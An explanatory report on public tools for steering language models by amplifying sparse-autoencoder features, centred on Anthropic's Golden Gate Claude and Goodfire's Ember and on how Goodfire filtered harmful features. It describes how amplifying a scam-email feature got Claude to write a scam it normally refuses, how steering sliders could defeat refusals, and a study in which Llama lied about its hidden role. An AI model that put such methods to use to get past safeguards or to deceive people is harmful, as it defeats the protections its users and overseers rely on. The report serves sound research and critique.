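# Public tools for steering language models by concept, and the limits placed on which concepts can be amplified

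## What does it mean to amplify a concept inside a language model?

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it that correspond to a particular concept. For example, turning up the concept of pirates strengthens that concept in the numbers the model uses to compute its next words. The user doesn't retrain the model or instruct it to talk like a pirate.

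Researchers were steering models in this general way by 2023, and companies and research projects began offering the method to the public in 2024. The two main services have been Ember, which the company Goodfire ran from December 2024 to February 2026, and Neuronpedia, a public site that is still running. Goodfire removed features it judged harmful from the set its users could see or steer. Neuronpedia's steering guide and terms of use don't list any barred features. Whether removing features this way protects anyone depends partly on what a concept is inside a model and how easy it is to amplify one.

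### Concepts as directions

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model, and each layer of the model updates that list in turn. In *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024) describes each layer as adding to, or subtracting from, a running total. Researchers call that total the residual stream, and the model uses the total after the last layer to predict the next token. The numbers for one token at one layer are the model's activations there. A hundred-token passage in a model with 32 layers produces 3,200 such lists.

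Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) that each concept involves many neurons (the units whose outputs make up the list) and that each neuron takes part in many concepts, so no single number means "bridge". A concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed set of proportions across the whole list, such as a small increase in one number and a decrease in another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of furriness. If a layer's activity lies far along the furriness direction, the model is at that point representing the input as strongly involving fur. To measure how far, one multiplies the layer's list by the direction's list entry by entry and adds up the products.

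The idea is older than chatbots. Subtracting the list of numbers for "France" from the list for "Paris" and adding the list for "Italy" gives a result near "Rome". Such arithmetic does not always work, though. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word lists, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. The survey also distinguishes the strong claim that every feature a network uses is a direction from the weak claim that some features are. The strong claim looks false, since several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Whether a concept looks like a direction can also depend on how the researcher frames it. In a model trained on records of Othello games, simple linear detectors told white pieces from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" pieces from "yours" with 99%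 accuracy.

Steering requires only the weak claim. A tool's list of concepts therefore includes only the directions people have found, not everything the model can represent.

A list of 4,000 numbers has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a model deals with far more concepts than that. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the extra concepts along directions that overlap slightly. The overlaps can stay small because spaces with thousands of dimensions contain an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles, but a hard push along one direction will still disturb others.

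### How a sparse autoencoder finds them

Ember and its predecessors got their directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of active features. A feature, here and in what follows, is a direction in the activity that tends to be active when a particular concept is present. Call the activity at one token and one layer $x$. In the notation of Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE first encodes it:

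$$h = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Each row of the table $W_{enc}$ gives a score for one feature. The constants $b_{enc}$ shift the scores, which in practice sets a threshold, and $\sigma$ is usually a function that turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result $h$ is much longer than $x$, but nearly all of its entries are zero. Then the SAE decodes:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

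Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. Multiplying each direction by that feature's value in $h$, then adding the results and the constants $b_{dec}$, gives $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of the original activity.

Training reduces both the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the sum of the entries of $h$. The penalty on the sum keeps the number of active features small. No one specifies in advance which concepts the SAE should learn. A person or, more often, another language model names the features after training by reading text that activates them.

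*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic paper that made the method famous, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model at the time. The largest SAE had 33,554,432 features, about 65% of which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any given token. The SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, which is good for so few active features but still leaves a lot out.

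The error term, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the model's activity that the SAE leaves out. If a tool replaced the model's activity with the SAE's copy, the model would lose everything in $\varepsilon$, and its writing would probably get worse for reasons unrelated to the concept. Both Anthropic and Goodfire therefore save the error, change the chosen feature in $h$, decode, and add the same error back.

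### Adding a vector and fixing a value

The simplest way to steer is to add something to the activity:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a steering vector, meaning any direction someone adds to the model's activity to change its behaviour, and the number $\alpha$ is the strength. The vector can be a column of $W_{dec}$, but it doesn't have to come from an SAE. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a common method, Contrastive Activation Addition, which runs pairs of contrasting examples through the model and averages the differences in activity.

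The alternative is to fix a feature at a set value, which researchers call clamping. The tool overwrites the feature's entry $h_i$ with a chosen number $c$, leaves every other entry alone, decodes, and adds back the error. Write that out and almost everything cancels:

$$x' = x + (c - h_i)\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's own column in $W_{dec}$. So clamping is addition too, but with a strength that the tool recalculates at every token. The push is large where the concept was absent and small where it was already strong. There is a difference in cost as well. As *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) points out, one can compute an added vector once and reuse it without running the SAE, whereas clamping needs the encoder's reading at each token.

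As an invented example, suppose the activity for each token is three numbers and the SAE has two features, "cooking" along (1, 0, 0) and "bridges" along (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the encoder subtracts 0.5 from the bridge score. On the word "flour" the activity is (3, 0.5, 0.2), so the cooking value is 3. The bridge score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.46, which falls below zero after the subtraction, so the bridge value is 0. The SAE's copy of the activity is (3, 0, 0), and the error is (0, 0.5, 0.2).

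The word "Brooklyn" appears later in the same recipe, with activity (1, 2.7, 3.6). Its cooking value is 1, its bridge value is 4, and its error is (0, 0.3, 0.4). The table gives the activity on both words before steering and after steering at strengths of 5 and −5.

| | "flour" | "Brooklyn" |
|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (3, 0.5, 0.2) | (1, 2.7, 3.6) |
| Add 5 × bridges | (3, 3.5, 4.2) | (1, 5.7, 7.6) |
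| Fix bridges at 5 | (3, 3.5, 4.2) | (1, 3.3, 4.4) |
| Add −5 × bridges | (3, −2.5, −3.8) | (1, −0.3, −0.4) |
| Fix bridges at −5 | (3, −2.5, −3.8) | (1, −2.7, −3.6) |

The two methods give identical results on "flour" because the bridge feature started at zero. They differ on "Brooklyn", where the feature started at 4: adding 5 raises it to 9, while fixing it at 5 raises it by only 1. Neither method changes the cooking value. But at a strength of 50, "flour" becomes (3, 30.5, 40.2), and the recipe makes up only a small part of what the later layers receive compared with the bridge.

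### Negative strengths and the usable range

Setting a feature's value to zero removes it, and a negative value also subtracts its direction from the model's activity. The SAE's encoder cannot produce negative values, so no ordinary text would give a feature one. Goodfire allowed negative values because they block the feature. This is presumably because anything later layers add toward the concept must first offset the amount subtracted.

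Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on bugs in code in several programming languages, but not on misspellings in ordinary English. When they gave Claude a short, correct program for adding two numbers and clamped the feature at three times its highest recorded value, Claude produced an error message for a fault that did not exist. They then gave it a program with a real bug and clamped the feature at minus five times that value, and Claude predicted the output the program would have had without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, Claude rewrote the code correctly, though the researchers say this last result was sensitive to the exact wording.

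Suppressing a concept seems to be harder than amplifying it. Goodfire often found near-duplicate features in its sparse autoencoder (SAE). Raising one normally worked, but preventing a behaviour frequently required setting several to negative values at once.

The meaning of a steering strength such as 5 depends on its units, so numbers from one tool do not carry over to another. Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of the feature's highest activation over the SAE's training text. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10, and typically had to go beyond the maximum to get interesting results. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model usually broke down, for instance by repeating one token endlessly. Goodfire, working with a different model and SAE, kept all its changes between −1 and 1 times the feature's maximum activation in its own text examples.

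Even within one tool, equal increases in strength can have unequal effects. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that effects were roughly linear at small strengths and tapered off as the strength grew. It attributes this to steering adding a constant amount to the log-odds of a concept. Equal steps in log-odds produce an S-shaped curve in probability, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias and reported mixed results, with successful steering only within a "sweet spot" of strengths.

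### Golden Gate Claude

On 23 May 2024, two days after *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, Anthropic put a steered model on its website, the first widely used public demonstration of feature steering. The steered feature came from the largest SAE and responded to the Golden Gate Bridge's name in English, Japanese, Greek, Russian and other languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text, and more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

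Anthropic amplified that one feature and let visitors chat with the resulting model. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that the model, when asked how to spend ten dollars, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In his own *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking for names for a pet pelican. The model suggested "Golden Gate" first, citing the orange colour and the suspension cables. A recipe he requested ended with pouring warm chocolate over the bridge. A notice told users not to expect "reasonable" responses, and Willison found the model gone about 24 hours after its release.

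The announcement gave no figure for the strength. In the paper, the researchers had clamped the feature at ten times its maximum, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic reported that when asked about its physical form, Claude answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of saying, as it usually does, that it has none. Lee described the public version as adding a bridge vector to the representation of every word, while the paper describes clamping. The difference hardly matters for most conversations, because the bridge feature is at zero on nearly all text, and there adding and clamping have the same effect, as they did on "flour".

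Anthropic distinguished the demonstration from system prompting and fine-tuning. A system prompt is text that a chatbot's operator attaches to every input, and it could have told Claude to pretend to be a bridge. Fine-tuning is further training on extra data, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged and alters only the activity that passes through them, so the original model is back as soon as the steering stops. It also leaves no instruction in the conversation for anyone to find. Anthropic called the change "precise" and "surgical", which is a fair description of where the intervention takes place but a generous one of its effects, since the model could not discuss ten dollars without bringing up a toll booth.

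In the rest of this report, "fixation" means that someone has amplified a concept so far that the model returns to it whatever the user asks. An "agenda" is a consistent slant or aim, set by someone other than the reader, that shapes a model's answers across topics. A fixation is hard to miss, but an agenda can influence answers without ever being named. Within days of the demonstration, UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) raised the worry of a model steered to produce answers favourable to a particular politician, which would be an agenda. Golden Gate Claude is strong evidence that steering can produce a fixation, but not much evidence about agendas either way, because the bridge was always obvious in its answers.

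### Who gets to choose the concept

Visitors to Golden Gate Claude had access to one feature, chosen by Anthropic, for one day. Anthropic wrote that the same techniques could strengthen or weaken features for dangerous computer code, criminal activity and deception, and that this might help make models safer. Amplifying a feature can also bring out harmful behavior. In one experiment, Anthropic found a feature that was active when Claude read scam emails. Claude normally refuses to write such an email, but it drafted one when the feature was amplified enough.

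Amplifying concepts could be used to remove a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that its customers could not do this, and that people with access to a model's parameters already knew much simpler ways to do it. Both points are sound, and both depend on who has access to the parameters. In *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) wanted everyone to have sliders for turning brevity and humour up and sycophancy down. He also noted that anyone with such controls could use them to get past a model's refusals.

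Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so only Anthropic could offer those sliders, and it offered a single setting. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and with suitable hardware and some programming skill they can read its activity, train an SAE and add whatever vector they like. Most people do neither the training nor the programming. They depend on a hosted interface, which is a website or programming interface for using a model on someone else's computers. The host decides which features appear and how far each one can be adjusted. In September 2024 Goodfire released an early hosted interface for Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, that let outsiders choose features themselves.

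## What did Goodfire's tools let outsiders do?

Goodfire opened its research preview on 25 September 2024. The website let users chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-parameter chat model, and showed them features they could turn up or down. Ember followed three months later, with a much larger model and a programming interface that let outsiders put a steered model into their own software.

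### The research preview

The features came from an SAE applied to the model's activity at layer 19. Goodfire trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, after finding that features learned from web text worked less well in chat. The company suspected that many features that affect a chatbot's behaviour are active on the special markers between turns of a conversation, which web pages don't contain. The features therefore reflected what people bring up with chatbots, including some material that Goodfire then filtered out.

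Claude wrote the labels that appeared as names on the menu. For each feature, Goodfire showed Claude passages that activated it, both weakly and strongly, and asked for a short description of what they had in common. In its stricter test of the labels, Goodfire gave a language model one label and four passages, one from the labeled feature and three from features with similar labels, and checked whether the model could pick the right passage.

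The most influential features often had poor labels. Many of them were active on punctuation or special markers, where the model was storing information about the conversation, but Claude tended to describe the marker instead of that information. A label also describes when a feature is active, not what happens when someone turns it up.

Few users could have guessed which of thousands of features had shaped a particular reply, so the preview suggested some. Its method was gradient attribution. Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Goodfire took the score of the token that the model actually chose and subtracted the average score:

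$$\mathcal{L}_{attrib} = \pi(\tau_t \mid \tau_{<t}) - \bar{\pi}$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the chosen token, $\tau_{<t}$ is all the text before it, $\pi$ is the chosen token's score and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average score over the vocabulary. The tool then calculated how fast the margin between the two scores would change if each feature's value rose slightly at each position in the text. For example, if raising a feature by 0.1 on one word would widen the margin by 0.05, the feature gets 0.5 for that word. The tool added up each feature's figures over all the words, and the preview displayed the features with the largest totals.

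Goodfire subtracted the average because some features raise the scores of nearly all tokens, which does little to favour any one of them. It also tried using the token's log-probability, but a feature can raise that just by making other tokens less likely, and the company found the mix of effects confusing to interpret. The suggestions were best treated as candidates to try, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and steering usually makes a large one.

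After picking a feature, the user could set it to any value from $-h_{max}$ to $h_{max}$, where $h_{max}$ was the feature's maximum in the labelling texts. Some features responded reliably, while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Goodfire conjectured that the model builds up some concepts over several layers, so an SAE at layer 19 captures only the part that exists by then, and later layers add the rest unaffected by the steering.

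Raising a behaviour usually took one feature, while suppressing it often took several near-duplicates. The duplicates arise partly because Goodfire trained the SAE with a penalty based on the sum of the feature values. Two features at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength, so training does not push the SAE to merge them. Goodfire added that a model's later layers might restore a concept that someone has removed, but amplify one that someone has added.

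Even this first version could change which subjects a model would discuss. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024) describes "Conscious Llama", a preset in the preview that combined several features so that the model discussed questions about consciousness in depth, which the unmodified Llama did not do. The post also makes a commercial case for steering. Developers can set a feature's strength to any number, so they could adjust the length of replies more gradually than by prompting for a concise answer, or keep different settings for ten groups of customers. The post recommends fine-tuning instead for teaching a model new facts, because steering can only draw on what the model has already learned.

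### What Ember added

Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024 with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Few people own hardware that can comfortably run the larger one, which has 70 billion parameters. With Ember, a developer's program sent a conversation and a list of feature changes to Goodfire's computers and got back the steered reply.

Developers who knew roughly what feature they wanted could search for it. According to Goodfire's *Accessing Features*, the search compared their words with the features' automated labels and returned the ten closest matches by default. It could therefore miss a useful feature with a bad label. Contrastive search avoided this problem by comparing two sets of conversations and returning the features that distinguished them. In the documentation's example, the replies to "Hi how are you?" are normal in one set and in pirate speech in the other.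 Developers could then rank the results by relevance to a phrase such as "writing style".

AutoSteer chose both the features to steer and their values. The user typed a short request, such as "be funny" or "answer like a lawyer", and did not have to look at any labels. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the tool as generating examples with and without the requested behaviour, finding SAE features that distinguished them, and optimising the value of each. The output was a short list of features and values, which the user could apply to a model. AutoSteer was therefore much like a contrastive search in which a machine wrote the two sets of conversations and also chose the strengths.

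Ember could also make a change depend on what the model was processing. Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality*, a tutorial for the company's earlier kit for Llama-3-8B, gives an example that raises the pirate feature to 0.5 only if a feature for whales has passed 0.1. The model answered a question about squids normally, but when asked about whales, it called them "the largest creatures in the seven seas" and addressed the user as "matey". Goodfire used the same approach to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. When features associated with a jailbreak became active, Ember turned up a feature for refusing. Mark Bissell, who works at Goodfire, used this kind of condition to bring Coca-Cola into a conversation about drinks.

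### From a request to a saved variant

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that talks like a pirate. Goodfire's *Quickstart* has them install a software package, enter a key that identifies their account, and create a variant of Llama 3.3 70B. A variant is a set of changes to the model's features that the developer can save, reload, and use like a separate model. The new variant contains no changes yet, so it behaves like ordinary Llama.

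The developer now has to find some features. They could hand the request to AutoSteer, but in the manual route they search for "talk like a pirate". On the earlier Llama-3-8B kit, Goodfire showed five results for that phrase:

- "The model should roleplay as a pirate"
- "Pirate-related language and themes"
- "Pirate characters and themes in fiction and role-playing games"
- "Mentions of rum, especially in pirate or cocktail contexts"
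- "The model's turn to speak while roleplaying as an expert"

The last of these features has little to do with pirates, and amplifying the one about rum might make the model talk like a bartender instead. In the tutorial, Goodfire chose the feature for pirate characters in fiction and set it to 0.6. When the user then wrote "Hello. How are you?", the model replied "Ahoy matey! I'm doin' swell, thank ye for askin'!" and offered to set sail.

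The kit could make such a change in two ways. "Pinning" fixed a feature at a chosen value, like the clamping described earlier, and "nudging", the default, biased the model towards the feature. Nudging probably worked by addition, although the tutorial describes it as amplifying a feature where it is already present. The example used nudging, and nothing in "Hello. How are you?" is about pirates, so multiplication would have left the feature's value at zero.

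If the developer isn't satisfied, they can check which features are active across the conversation or on a single word, and change the settings. They can also add conditions. The quickstart makes the model funny whenever it is talking like a pirate, and then stops it from writing if the pirate features go above 0.75.

Finally, the developer saves the variant as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and can load it later to generate more replies. Goodfire also let developers call Ember through OpenAI's software library. The example request there contains the name of the ordinary Llama model and puts the feature changes in a separate field called "controller". So a variant is a set of instructions for altering Llama while it runs, and saving one doesn't involve copying the model's 70 billion parameters.

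People who didn't want to write code could use Ember's chat interface, which kept the attribution method from the preview. In his conference talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Bissell (2025) gave the model his email address and told it never to reveal the address. The model agreed, then revealed it as soon as he asked. He selected the word "confidential" in the model's earlier reply, and Ember listed features for professionalism, for taking matters seriously and for sensitive information. After he raised the sensitive-information feature by about 60%, the model refused to disclose the address. This was a single reply in a live demonstration, so it doesn't show how often these steps work.

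### The pirate test

In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), Goodfire also used a pirate feature to show what happens as the strength increases. The company asked Llama about the Andromeda Galaxy while raising the feature by different amounts. Claude then scored each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

At a strength of 0.4, a few bits of pirate speech appeared in an otherwise normal answer. At around 0.5, the style changed completely and Claude's marks jumped. A sudden jump would be expected if steering adds steadily to the log-odds of a concept, as the previous section described. At 0.6, the answer was in full pirate style and most of the facts were still right, but the size of the galaxy was wrong.

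At 1.0, many of the facts were wrong. The model had started giving quantities in nautical units such as knots and had shrunk them to much more ordinary sizes. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but Claude, which had not been asked to check the astronomy, still gave the answer a high mark.

Goodfire itself pointed out that last result. It suggested that asking the judge about accuracy would probably fix the problem, but warned that there might be others like it. The result is awkward for Goodfire because the company relied largely on language models to evaluate steering. A developer who tuned a variant using such scores could end up with one that played a charming pirate but gave wrong answers.

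The errors also involved knots and small distances, which a sailor might use, so the pirate feature seems to have changed the content of the model's answers as well as their style. But the test covered only one question and one behaviour, and Goodfire said it did not know how steering damaged the model's recall of facts.

Ember users often found that a little steering did nothing and a lot produced gibberish, with a "sweet spot" in between. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, attributed this to moving the model's activity in a straight line. Where a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, he explained, moving straight from Monday to Friday takes the activity through the middle, which does not correspond to any day and which the model has not learned to handle. He said that Goodfire could now follow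 the curve and avoid the damage.

The argument is plausible and fits the evidence that not every concept is a single direction. But it doesn't fully explain the pirate test, because the model's answers became factually wrong well before they became ungrammatical, and the answer at 1.4 was still coherent enough to impress Claude.

### Who used it, and what happened to it

At launch, Goodfire named three users: Rakuten, a Japanese internet company; Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour; and Haize Labs, which looks for ways to make models fail. It said early partners' work included turning up features to improve results on safety benchmarks, studying how models handle personal information, and looking for new scientific knowledge in specialised models. Bissell later reported that Rakuten used Ember to detect personal information in several languages and that Haize Labs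 used it to probe models for weaknesses.

Much of the reported use involved reading features rather than changing them. SAE features were not always the best choice for this. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 interview with Goodfire staff, notes that detectors trained directly on a model's activity sometimes beat those built on SAE features, including at spotting personal information.

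By April 2025, Goodfire was describing Ember as a general platform for studying many kinds of AI model, and the two Llamas as an early application of it. In February 2026, it added a notice to its older posts, including the one with the pirate test, announcing that it had deprecated its "SAE demo interface and API". The notice gives no reason. In the interview about Silico, Balsam called steering "cheating" as a solution, because it proves that a mechanism matters without producing a model that works properly in the first place, but he did not give this as the reason for closing Ember.

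Goodfire itself continued to steer models. In the month of the notice, its staff gave Latent Space a live demonstration on Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. They amplified a feature for Gen-Z slang in several layers at once, and the model could still use its software tools.

The company's later product is Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on other models. It costs 1,000 dollars a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution, with grants for some researchers. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* invites visitors to request access. Silico can do far more than Ember could, but Goodfire sells it to people who build and study models, and it is a poor substitute for a public chat page where users can pick concepts to amplify from a list.

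The features could still be used after the service closed. Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) had released the SAEs for both of Ember's models on 10 January 2025, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Anyone who had downloaded them and could run Llama could keep steering it without Goodfire, but people who had relied on the hosted version needed another host.

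## Which features did Goodfire withhold, and how could it tell them apart?

Goodfire filtered harmful features out of its SAEs before releasing them through Ember and as downloads. It called this "feature moderation". *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, by chief scientist Thomas McGrath, lists the targets as features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material, and malicious behaviours. Goodfire also screened the text going into and out of Ember, and it let safety researchers ask for the removed features.

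### What counted as harmful

McGrath's page doesn't define the three categories or give examples, but Goodfire wrote in December 2024 that most of the harmful features in its SAEs related to graphic descriptions of crime. It traced them to the SAEs' training data, LMSYS-Chat-1M, where violent crime evidently came up often enough to get its own features.

For the September preview, Goodfire filtered out harmful features and harmful "feature samples", presumably the example passages that illustrate a feature. Part of this moderation was therefore about what visitors might read, which only requires knowing what kind of text activates a feature. Preventing people from steering a model into harmful behaviour is harder, because it depends on what the model does when someone turns the feature up.

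Goodfire argued that releasing SAEs for the leading open models of the time would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models were not capable enough, and it promised to develop safety evaluations as its work grew. The argument is fairly convincing for weapons, since steering can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, but less so for persuasion, because a chatbot can slant its ordinary answers without being unusually persuasive. None of the three categories would obviously cover a feature for a political party or a brand.

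### How much Goodfire removed

Goodfire reported removing about 30% of the features in its Llama 3.1 8B SAE and 3.5% of those in its Llama 3.3 70B SAE. Both figures include dead features, which are never active on the text used to check them, so they are only upper bounds on the share removed as harmful. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) worked with both SAEs in *The Secret Agenda* and put each at about 65,000 features. If that is the full count, Goodfire removed at most about 19,500 harmful features from the smaller model's SAE and 2,300 from the larger one's.

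The gap is more likely due to dead features than to one SAE having more than eight times as many harmful features as the other, since both were trained on the same collection of chats. Dead features are common, and their number varies a lot between SAEs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found that dead features made up as much as 29% of some SAEs for Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google.

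Removing dead features also matters for safety. If no text activates a feature, there are no examples from which to write a label, so filtering by label or example doesn't work on it. A user could still add the feature's direction to the model's activity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia had classified as dead and tried thousands of prompts designed to activate them. They succeeded with 62% of those in the residual stream, where Goodfire's SAEs operate. Most of these took a prompt of only two tokens, including the standard marker for the beginning of a text.

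Goodfire's users probably lost few useful controls this way. McGrath (2024) noted in *Understanding and steering Llama 3* that features that are very rarely active are often dead or steer very poorly. By removing the dead ones, Goodfire avoided offering controls it could not describe.

In its safety page, release posts and model cards, Goodfire doesn't list the features it removed or say how many of them were live. It also gives no error rate and doesn't explain whether a person, a classifier or both decided what to remove. Looking for gaps in the released SAE isn't enough to identify the removed features either. For example, Neuronpedia's entry for feature 44478 of the 70B SAE has no label and no known activations, which could mean that Goodfire removed the feature or that it was always dead.

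Goodfire also removed toxic features from the downloadable SAEs before releasing them, according to its model cards for the 8B and 70B versions, the pages that describe the files. Balsam and colleagues didn't mention this in their January 2025 announcement. Goodfire doesn't specify whether it removed exactly the same features from the downloads as from Ember. In September 2026, it still offered both files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and had last updated them on 11 January 2025.

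Filtering the downloads required better judgement from Goodfire than filtering Ember did, because the company could remove a feature from Ember's menu at any time but can't take one back from someone who has already saved the file.

### How a feature gets its label

An SAE's features begin as rows and columns of numbers, so filtering them requires some description of them. Reading examples for 65,000 features, at one minute per feature, would take a person more than 1,000 hours. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on how automated labelling goes wrong, reports that researchers who inspect features by hand typically look at around a hundred. Goodfire already had labels Claude had written for its live features, and the passages Claude had based them on. Its filter probably used the labels, the passages, or both.

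To see what a filter could learn from these labels, take an invented feature that is active on descriptions of stabbings:

1. Goodfire runs conversations through Llama and records the tokens on which the feature is active. Each sample typically contains one such token and the text before it.
2. It shows Claude a range of samples. The strongest might all come from crime stories, while weaker ones might include a chef's knife. Claude's label might be "violent attacks with knives".
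3. It gives a language model the label along with one passage that activates the feature and one distractor that doesn't. The share of correct choices is the label's score, and guessing would give 50%.
4. It runs the stricter four-passage test described earlier, taking the wrong passages from features whose labels are among the ten closest in meaning. It repeats this ten times, and guessing would give 25%.

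The samples typically stop at the active token, so they don't include what the model wrote next. Claude can therefore describe the situation in which the feature is active but has little evidence about what effect the feature has.

A label can also pass the distractor test if it names the right subject but is wrong about what activates the feature. Suppose the feature is active when the assistant refuses to describe a stabbing. The label "violent attacks with knives" would still pick out the right passage if the distractor were about tax returns. The test with neighbouring labels is harder, but it would reveal the mistake only if one of the neighbours were a feature for actual descriptions of stabbings. Goodfire concluded that its labels could distinguish even similar features, which is useful for search but doesn't show that the labels separate harmful features from protective ones.

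Goodfire admitted that Claude often labelled the most influential features by the punctuation or marker they were active on, which is a serious problem for a filter that reads labels. Suppose a feature is active on a question mark because the user has just asked for something illegal. If Claude labelled it "question marks at the end of requests", nothing in the label would show that the feature should be removed. Such a filter is therefore especially likely to make mistakes about features that change the model's behaviour a lot.

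Other labelling systems make more obvious mistakes. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. None of the texts the researchers generated from that label activated the feature, which was actually about the Dart programming language. Neuronpedia labelled another feature "third-person singular verbs", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

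Such errors can be common enough to distort research. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe features and compared their descriptions with existing automated labels. The researchers examined the apparent errors and traced 43.5% to poor labels, while only 27% were clearly mistakes by the trained models. These percentages apply to the disagreements, not to all labels. The researchers also didn't examine Goodfire's filter, so their figures can't substitute for its missing error rate.

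*DECODE* also points out that SAE features have no true explanation to check a label against, and that different labelling models often contradict each other about the same feature. It identifies one type of failure in which a label omits the context its examples share, such as their topic or tone. A moderator needs that context, because the same violent sentence could come from a novel, a news report, a threat or a refusal.

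### Why a label doesn't predict what steering will do

Even a perfect description of the text that activates a feature wouldn't tell a moderator how changing the feature affects the model's output. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses a two-part standard for when a part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept appears in the input, and changing it must change the role the concept plays in the output. Automated labels draw only on evidence for the first condition and, as Ronge and colleagues note, are independent of the feature's influence on the model's behaviour.

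The text that activates a feature sometimes matches what the model writes when the feature is amplified. Anthropic's scam-email feature was active when Claude read scams, and amplifying it made Claude write one. But a model needs to recognise harmful material for several reasons, including to refuse requests for it. Amplifying a feature that is active on threats could make the model produce threats, warn about them or refuse to continue, and the passages that activate the feature might look much the same in each case.

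Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels written from text that activates a feature with labels written from evidence about the model's output. For each label, they amplified its feature and two others chosen at random, collected the texts that the model wrote under each, and asked a language model which set of texts matched the label. Labels written from activating text generally did worse.

One of their ways of getting that evidence is cheap. It takes the feature's direction $w_i$, the same column of the SAE's decoder that steering adds to the model's activity, and sends it straight to the model's last step:

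$$s = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(w_i)$$

LayerNorm rescales the list of numbers, as the model does before it chooses a token, and the table $W_U$ converts the result into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The feature most directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores. This method is only a rough guide because it skips the layers between the SAE and the output. In their other method, the researchers amplify the feature and record which tokens' scores change most.

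In one example, a feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it promotes the idea of war. The feature seems to be responsible for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A filter would probably allow the feature if it were described as "business competition", but might remove it if it were described as "war".

The researchers also compared the two kinds of description for 100 features by hand. In 41 cases the descriptions were similar. In 23, the description from the output was a more general version of the one from activating text, and in another 23 they covered different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13 they had no clear relation. The researchers compared only descriptions that had passed their automatic tests, so agreement may be lower among features in general.

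Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall. Goodfire had similarly suggested in September 2024 that labelling might improve if it focused on what happens when someone raises or removes a feature. It presented this as future work, and its posts about Ember don't indicate that it used the idea for moderation.

DeLeeuw and colleagues found that a feature's label in Goodfire's tool did not always predict its effect. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side, and gave Llama 3.3 70B that role at the point where the other players demanded to know which side it was on. Llama lied. The researchers then searched Goodfire's menu for features with labels about deception, including "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and set them to −1 and to +1. Llama still lied at both settings, although turning down the banana feature could stop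 it from mentioning bananas.

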